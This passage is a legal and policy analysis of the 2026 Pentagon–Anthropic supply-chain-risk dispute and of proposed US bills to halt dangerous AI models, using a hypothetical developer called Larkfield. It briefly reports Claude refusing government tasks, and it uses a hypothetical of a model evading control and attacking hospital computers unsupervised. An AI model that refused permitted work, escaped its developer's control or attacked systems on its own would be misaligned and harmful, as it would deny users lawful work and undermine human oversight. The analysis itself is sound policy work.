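All of these claims came up together in 2026. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its contractual restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most of what followed is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

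On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his department's terms. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

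At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification three days later.

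Hegseth made two designations on 3 March under different procurement laws. One, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Challenges to designations under the 2018 law go straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one suit there and another in a California trial court.

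### The judgment of 27 August

Judge Rita Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott on 26 March, writing that "this appears to be classic First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). She made the result final on 27 August, although she rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and some claims against individual agencies.

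The government argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had also argued in March that refusing a contract term is not speech, but that punishing a company for its public statements about the refusal would still be retaliation. Lin found that Amodei's public statements were protected and that officials had punished Anthropic for them. She did not need to decide whether Claude itself is speech.

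Her evidence of motive came largely from the officials' own words. Hegseth complained in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the Pentagon's memo that the risk had increased when Anthropic became hostile "through the press". The officials' conduct also did not suggest that they feared a saboteur. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said that "we are very close here".

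The government also retreated from the memo's technical claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process, because officials had given it no hearing beforehand and had shown no urgency that justified skipping one. She considered the designation arbitrary and outside the statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered such measures.

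Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, which Lin expressly allowed, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work.

### The decision of 25 September

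The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Section 4713 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas considered training a model to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation. He found that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

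Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas therefore did not need the theory that had failed in California. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed the problem. They rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the definition.

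The difference in wording explains much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a commercial boycott as well as a designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's control over its own purchases and its contractors' work for it, and judges give the government more room when it acts as a customer.

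But the constitutional rulings are hard to reconcile completely. Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same quarrel, so if anger at Amodei's statements was a substantial reason for one, it was probably a substantial reason for the other. The most plausible way to reconcile them is that, without that anger, the Pentagon would still have dropped a supplier with unacceptable terms but would not have tried to cut it off from other customers.

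The courts also treated skipped procedures differently. Lin held that the Pentagon's admitted procedural errors under Section 3252 had done real harm. According to Anthropic's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority excused any shortfall under Section 4713 because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that description is right, the reasoning is troubling for any licensing law, because it weakens the right to be heard most when an official has firmly made up his mind.

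Lin's judgment is the closer precedent for an AI licence in one respect. She held that the government had used its power as a sovereign, not as a customer, and a licensor also acts as a sovereign when it forbids a model to everyone. But a trial court's ruling binds no other court, and a licensing law that covers "any person" who does something broadly described would look more like Section 4713. Anthropic won its statutory claim in California because of one word in the statute, "adversary", and officials had a second law without that word. If Congress passed a narrow licensing law but left export controls unchanged, officials could similarly fall back on those controls.

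### The appeals

The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in the California case after Lin's August judgment.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, warning that American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels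 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit had reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

### How long a developer has to wait

Larkfield, in the earlier example, expected to earn $20 million a day from its new model. If an official order took the model off the market and Larkfield sued the same day, the timetable of Anthropic's two suits would give these losses:

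| Step in Anthropic's suits | Days after filing | Larkfield's lost sales by then |
|---|---|---|
| California court blocks the government's actions for now | 17 | $340 million |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | 30 | $600 million |
| California judgment | 171 | $3.4 billion |
| D.C. Circuit decision | 200 | $4 billion |

The June export order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If a court had moved as quickly as Lin did, an injunction would have arrived the day before the commerce secretary withdrew the order, and a final judgment would have come five months too late. Interim relief is therefore the only court remedy that helps much against a short order, and a company cannot count on getting it.

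In April, the D.C. Circuit refused for now to halt the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they thought "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping courts from controlling military technology during a war. An AI regulator that blocks a model over biological weapons could make much the same argument.

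Courts can be faster. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case fifteen days after a judge first stopped the *New York Times* from publishing. It could act that quickly partly because the government had to justify the restraint and everyone agreed that a newspaper was speech.

A first-time applicant is in a worse position than Anthropic was. Lin's injunction restored the situation before 27 February, when agencies were free to use Claude. Restoring Larkfield's position before a lawsuit would leave it without a licence. It would have to persuade a judge to order the release of a model that officials call dangerous, which few judges would do before a full hearing. If courts treated the model as speech and applied *Freedman*, the licensor would have to go to court instead, so delay would no longer favour it.

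### Secrecy and fear of reprisal

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of the officials' reasons, because Trump and Hegseth announced them to millions of people and the memo repeated some of them. Even so, the Pentagon did not show Anthropic the documents behind the Section 3252 designation until after the company had sued. If a more careful official wrote only about test results and discussed the other reasons by phone, the same decision, made for the same reasons, would probably survive a court challenge.

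Anthropic could also afford the fight. It told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Yet Harris and Cho note that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to over $47 billion in May, and that Claude became Apple's most popular free app in the United States the day after the announcement. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Larkfield, with one unreleased model and no other source of revenue, might run out of money before it could win.

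Others may stay quiet because of the case. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, published in Tech Policy Press by someone who filed a brief in the case, argues that striking down one order at a time achieves little when officials can reuse the tactic in a new form.

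Some companies sue despite this fear, as Anthropic and ABC did in 2026. But Anthropic had a model the government wanted. In April, while both suits were under way, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to use the new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A developer whose models the government does not need takes a bigger risk by suing.

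## How a licensing law could be written to resist capture and reuse

Few developers can count on a court to rule in time to save a model, so a lot depends on what the statute lets officials do before anyone sues. Nearly every provision that could restrain them appears in some bill or draft that circulated in Washington in 2026. Each has a drawback, usually that a rule that stops a vindictive official from blocking a safe model also makes it harder for a careful official to block a dangerous one. Congress has to write the rule without knowing which kind of official will hold the office.

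### Which dangers count

A closed list of risks is the most direct protection against reuse. Officials who disliked a model's politics would have to claim that it was dangerous in one of the listed ways, and test results could contradict them. But the list will leave out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has such a list. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

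- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include political persuasion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes that European law also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A European regulator could therefore respond to a model that spreads propaganda, but officials would have to decide which persuasion counts as manipulation.

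No test can show whether an outbreak would kill 40 people or 60, so in practice the casualty figure mostly excludes dangers that are small by nature, such as bad medical advice that harms one patient at a time.

The word "imminent" may not limit them much either. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so any model that poses a material catastrophic risk today arguably qualifies, even if nobody expects any harm for years. A judge might read the definition more narrowly, because this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant.

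Numerical thresholds also decide which developers the law covers. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Officials can raise that number by rule but cannot lower it, so an ambitious regulator could not gradually extend its power to small companies and university laboratories. It also means officials could not adjust the threshold downwards as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2027 will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2030, far below the threshold. According to CSIS, the EU lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, which closes the gap but gives officials more discretion.

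### Deadlines, defaults and reasons

A shall-issue rule, like the one for aircraft designs, requires officials to approve any company that qualifies, which makes it harder for them to demand a favour in return for approval. It also requires them to approve a model that meets every condition but still worries the people who tested it. Aircraft regulators can accept that risk because engineers have had a century to learn which conditions matter, while AI testers have had only a few years.

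The rule also needs a deadline, after which a developer may release its model if officials have not answered. As the example of the ten-week delay showed, a deadline without that default does not protect the developer. But default release lets untested models out when the agency has too few staff. If the agency can test four models a month and developers submit six, two go out untested each month, however dangerous they are. A president who dislikes regulation could raise that number without approving any models, by leaving posts at the agency empty.

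Congress could reduce the problem by basing the default on whether the developer can undo a release. If the deadline passes, a model that runs on the developer's own servers could be released, since the developer can switch it off if late tests find something wrong. A model whose weights the developer plans to publish could be held longer, with a judge deciding on any extension. Like Anthropic's framework, this rule would favour companies that keep their weights private.

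The main American bills avoid much of the difficulty because they create halt powers rather than licences. Orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire by default. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it lapses after at most 45 days unless the secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it based on the facts at that time, which the secretary can do any number of times.

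Written reasons make a pretext easier to detect, as the documents in the census case did. But they take time to write, and an exact account of how a model helps attackers might also help attackers. Under the FRONTIER Act, every final order must state its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it, and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The secretary must publish the order, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

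These requirements have two gaps. The duty to publish doesn't cover provisional orders, so one could stay secret for weeks, although committees in both chambers of Congress would get a copy within three days. The secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the secretary "has published methods" for one. The section on emergency orders doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary who doesn't want to test a claim can avoid the assessment by not publishing them.

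A requirement to publish reasons would not cover an informal request, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. A statute could also require officials to log every contact with a developer or the White House about a particular model, and to release the log after a few months. Officials could still hold private meetings and leave them out of the log, but that would be illegal.

### A secretary, a commission or a judge

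The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to a single official, the secretary, whom the president can dismiss. The secretary appoints a new under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote, and must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, seems a fair criticism, because none of the bill's nine sections is about setting up the office.

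A commission would divide the decision among several members, but after the Supreme Court's ruling on removal, a president could dismiss them too. A commission would still have some value, because a member who disagrees could publish a dissent before being dismissed. It would also decide more slowly than a single secretary.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, leaves the decision to suspend a model to a federal judge, as the company's June framework did. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. to order the suspension. The judge might know little about AI and would need time to hear both sides. She could refuse a bad request from Commerce, but she could not suspend a model unless Commerce asked.

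### The proposals in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow down or stop them. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

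Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing at American cloud prices, and covers an operator offering it to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has no sales yet and would be exempt, however dangerous its first model was. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

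The European Commission already holds a comparable power. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Review | Reach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
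| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed conduct | Agency hearing; a court only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Training, release and internal use | In House committee; November outline would change its effect on state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting others | Covered incident outside testing | No special review reported | Systems offered to others | In House committee |
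| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Judge decides before any halt | Release and use; critics read it as reaching development too | Draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | EU courts | Mainly models on the EU market | Law; enforcement powers date from August 2026 |

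The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. This draft may matter more than any of the American bills in the table because of Thune's position, but the article does not describe who could halt a model under it.

The FRONTIER Act has not advanced since July, when the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revision that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast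 found no new bill text a week later.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, and in January he joins the House Democratic leadership. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

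### Whether Anthropic set the bar too high

The AEGIS draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones objected that the government would be powerless against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count.

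Anthropic replies that the threshold follows California law, and the wording does mirror the state's SB 53, as Business Today reports. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a transparency law, which requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. The figures in that law help define what a company must plan for and disclose, while the AEGIS draft uses them to define when the government may stop a company. A halt is more drastic than a disclosure rule, so a high threshold may be reasonable, but the California precedent doesn't show that this one is right.

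The critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, but it uses the same two figures and has the same problem, so they need a different objection. CSIS found that all current American bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the imminent catastrophe, and the judge would give that explanation no deference. The draft also tells the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, but lists nothing to weigh against that harm. American judges normally consider both sides' losses and the public interest before they issue an injunction. If Calvin has read the draft correctly, the Commerce Department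 might find it harder to stop a catastrophic model under this law than under existing ones.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also offered the best defence of those weaknesses, which is that these powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against an AI company he dislikes. That is much like what happened to Anthropic in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the company now worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The draft's text doesn't establish Anthropic's motive. A standard demanding enough to protect Larkfield from a vindictive president would make it equally hard for a sensible president to stop a reckless developer.

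Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator, pointed out that Anthropic's own June framework opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. He considers the draft weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the draft left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz reports that Cimino promised to revise the text so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models.

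### If officials repeated the June order

Suppose that on a Friday evening a commerce secretary again orders a developer to cut off its best model, which it trained with more than 10^26 operations, over a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning by explaining in writing why there was no time to give one. The order would have to describe the danger and any possible fix, so the developer would know more than Anthropic did in June. But the developer probably couldn't challenge the order in court right away, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the secretary would have thirty days to decide and could choose the hearing officer. An order as short as the one in June could end before any court had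 jurisdiction. At $20 million a day, Larkfield would lose $900 million in 45 days.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A claim that a particular order punished the developer for its speech doesn't clearly fall under either. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear it anyway. But the developer could lose weeks arguing over whether the court can hear the claim.

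Anthropic's best technical argument in June, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, might not have helped under the FRONTIER Act either. The Act disregards information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so this exclusion does not cover information from a rival's chatbot. The developer could still argue that help from a rival's model is "publicly available" under the main definition, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

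The secretary might prefer to use export controls again. The bill tries to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once over an order that bypassed this procedure. But the bill's limit applies only to orders issued because of such a risk. The June letter did not explain the restrictions and cited a rule on foreign military intelligence. A careful official would cite only the military intelligence rule, and the developer would have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for the order.

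If Commerce used the process in the AEGIS draft, an order like Friday's could not take effect until a judge agreed. But the ban on halts described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* covers only agencies other than Commerce. The draft also leaves export controls in place, so Commerce could still send the same letter after the bill became law.

Homeland Security would probably have had no covered incident to act on under the Kill Switch Act, because researchers found the June flaw by probing the model, and the bill excludes that sort of structured testing. Commerce could still have acted under the older law.

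### A dangerous model from a political ally

Most of these safeguards restrain an official who wants to deny a license. Suppose instead that a friend of the president plans to release a model that evaluators consider catastrophically dangerous, and the White House wants it on sale before an election.

None of the three American proposals requires approval, so the official only has to do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the secretary "for consideration", which could last indefinitely. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must list the orders the secretary issued but need not mention referrals that led to no order. A court would be unlikely to help, because judges usually refuse to review a decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to make the FDA act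 against the drugs that states used for executions.

The July text gives state officials a partial check. A state attorney general who opts in receives the evaluators' reports and can sue to enforce the assessment and reporting duties. That might expose the danger, but it would not let the state halt the model. Trahan's November outline might do more if a state had its own stricter law and the revision preserved it.

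The AEGIS draft performs worst in this case. Only Commerce could ask the judge for a halt, and no other federal official could act. Calvin reads the draft as also stopping states from suspending a model to protect their citizens. On that reading, no government could stop a company with a friend at Commerce. The Kill Switch Act fails more simply, because Homeland Security would not issue the order.

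A statute could require officials to publish every referral and their response, leaving out technical details. It could also let a state attorney general ask the court for a halt if the secretary had not acted within a week. That would create a second route for abuse, since a hostile state could harass a developer that the federal government considered safe, and many attorneys general have political ambitions. But a judge would still have to agree, so the risk would be smaller than if states could order halts themselves.

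### Evaluators who need the business

Independent evaluators keep safety findings out of politicians' hands, but Weil's warning about certifiers who want repeat business applies to them too, especially when they have few customers. If five large developers divided their business equally among three evaluators, each evaluator would average 1.67 clients and would lose 60% of its income if one left.

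The AEGIS draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter. Only the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the under secretary. The evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. That gives evaluators a good reason not to be lenient. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can show wilful misconduct by clear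 and convincing evidence, so a merely careless evaluator would face little risk of liability.

It also exposes evaluators to political pressure. They judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a very loose standard. An under secretary who wanted a developer to fail could tell its evaluator that the evaluator's methods looked obsolete, which is one of the grounds for revoking an evaluator's licence. The evaluator would then depend on the developer for income and on the administration for permission to operate.

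The Kill Switch Act, as its sponsors and the press describe it, relies mainly on companies to report their own incidents within 15 days. This avoids the risk of captured evaluators, but it also leaves nobody independent to check the companies' reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would change who does the evaluating. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an ARI paper, argues that there is not yet a market in independent evaluation, so the government must do the work first and gradually hand it over to private bodies it has approved. In another proposal, ARI would let developers choose an accredited verifier but also require audits assigned by the government. If officials picked the auditors, they could send a hostile one to Larkfield and a friendly one to its rival. Drawing auditors by public lottery would take that choice away from officials and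 remove auditors' reward for pleasing a client. Developers would object that an auditor who sees Larkfield's secrets this year might be inside a competitor's offices the next, so the statute would need strict confidentiality rules.

### An emergency measured in hours

Suppose a released model starts breaking into hospital computers at two in the morning, with no human directing it, and the damage grows every hour.

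The FRONTIER Act suits this case best. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the secretary can issue it without the technical assessment or advance notice. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so the developer could not evade it by quickly retraining the model. But if copies of the weights are running on strangers' computers, the developer cannot shut them down, even when facing a fine of $10 million a day.

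The Kill Switch Act deals with part of that problem by requiring developers to build in advance the means of stopping their systems. It would probably be useful alongside any of the other bills. Its 15-day reporting deadline is a weakness in an emergency, although a frightened company would presumably report sooner. The Act also could not recall weights that a developer had already published.

The AEGIS draft's process for ordering a halt looks too slow. An evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce, which would then have to explain why nothing short of a halt would work and go to a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and under the ordinary rules they can do so without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days. But if Calvin is right about what the draft requires, officials might not be able to prepare the case overnight.

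Combining the two approaches would work better than either alone. The secretary could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after three days unless a judge extended it. Larkfield's worst loss from an unjustified order would fall from $900 million to $60 million. Congress would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order on the fourth day. The FRONTIER Act already bans a second provisional order over substantially the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. Three days could still ruin a product launch, and judges would probably grant most extensions when officials warned of mass deaths. But officials would have to defend their reasons in court within the week.

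### Older powers and later Congresses

The Kill Switch Act seems to add a power without taking any away. The AEGIS draft would restrain every federal agency except the one that acted in June. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest because it also binds the president and the Commerce Department, but it leaves them free to restrict a model on any ground other than imminent catastrophe. Officials could still cancel contracts or open investigations under other laws.

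The EU's AI Act also left older powers in place, including the privacy law that Italy's data protection authority used against ChatGPT in 2023, before the Act existed. OpenAI then withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks.

A broader bar would cover any order that in effect takes a model away from American customers, whatever reason officials gave. Commerce could still stop a developer from sending weights to a foreign army, but it could not use a ban on access by foreigners to force a shutdown at home. The drawback is that some unforeseen order, perhaps a justified one, would have to go through a procedure that does not suit it. That seems acceptable if the procedure includes a fast emergency order.

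No bar of this kind can bind a later Congress. The Constitution gives each Congress the same legislative power, and a statute that nobody could repeal would amount to a constitutional amendment passed by ordinary majorities. The FRONTIER Act tries to guard against accidental repeal by providing that no other law may authorise a halt over imminent catastrophic risk unless it "expressly refers to this section". But the Supreme Court explained in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress may ignore such an instruction and show in other ways that it means to depart from the earlier law. A short provision in a large defence bill could therefore override the FRONTIER Act's restriction.

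Limits in a statute are still worth having, because the obstacles in Congress that keep a power alive protect its limits too.

A sunset clause guards against a power that outlives its purpose, but it could also remove those limits. The FRONTIER Act limits how long each order lasts but not how long the secretary may go on issuing them. If Congress added an expiry date for the whole Act, the bar on other routes would expire too, and officials would go back to improvising with export controls. If only the halt power expired, the bar would stay in force, and nobody could lawfully halt a model over an imminent catastrophe until Congress voted again. Legislators would then face heavy pressure to renew the power on whatever terms the president would sign.
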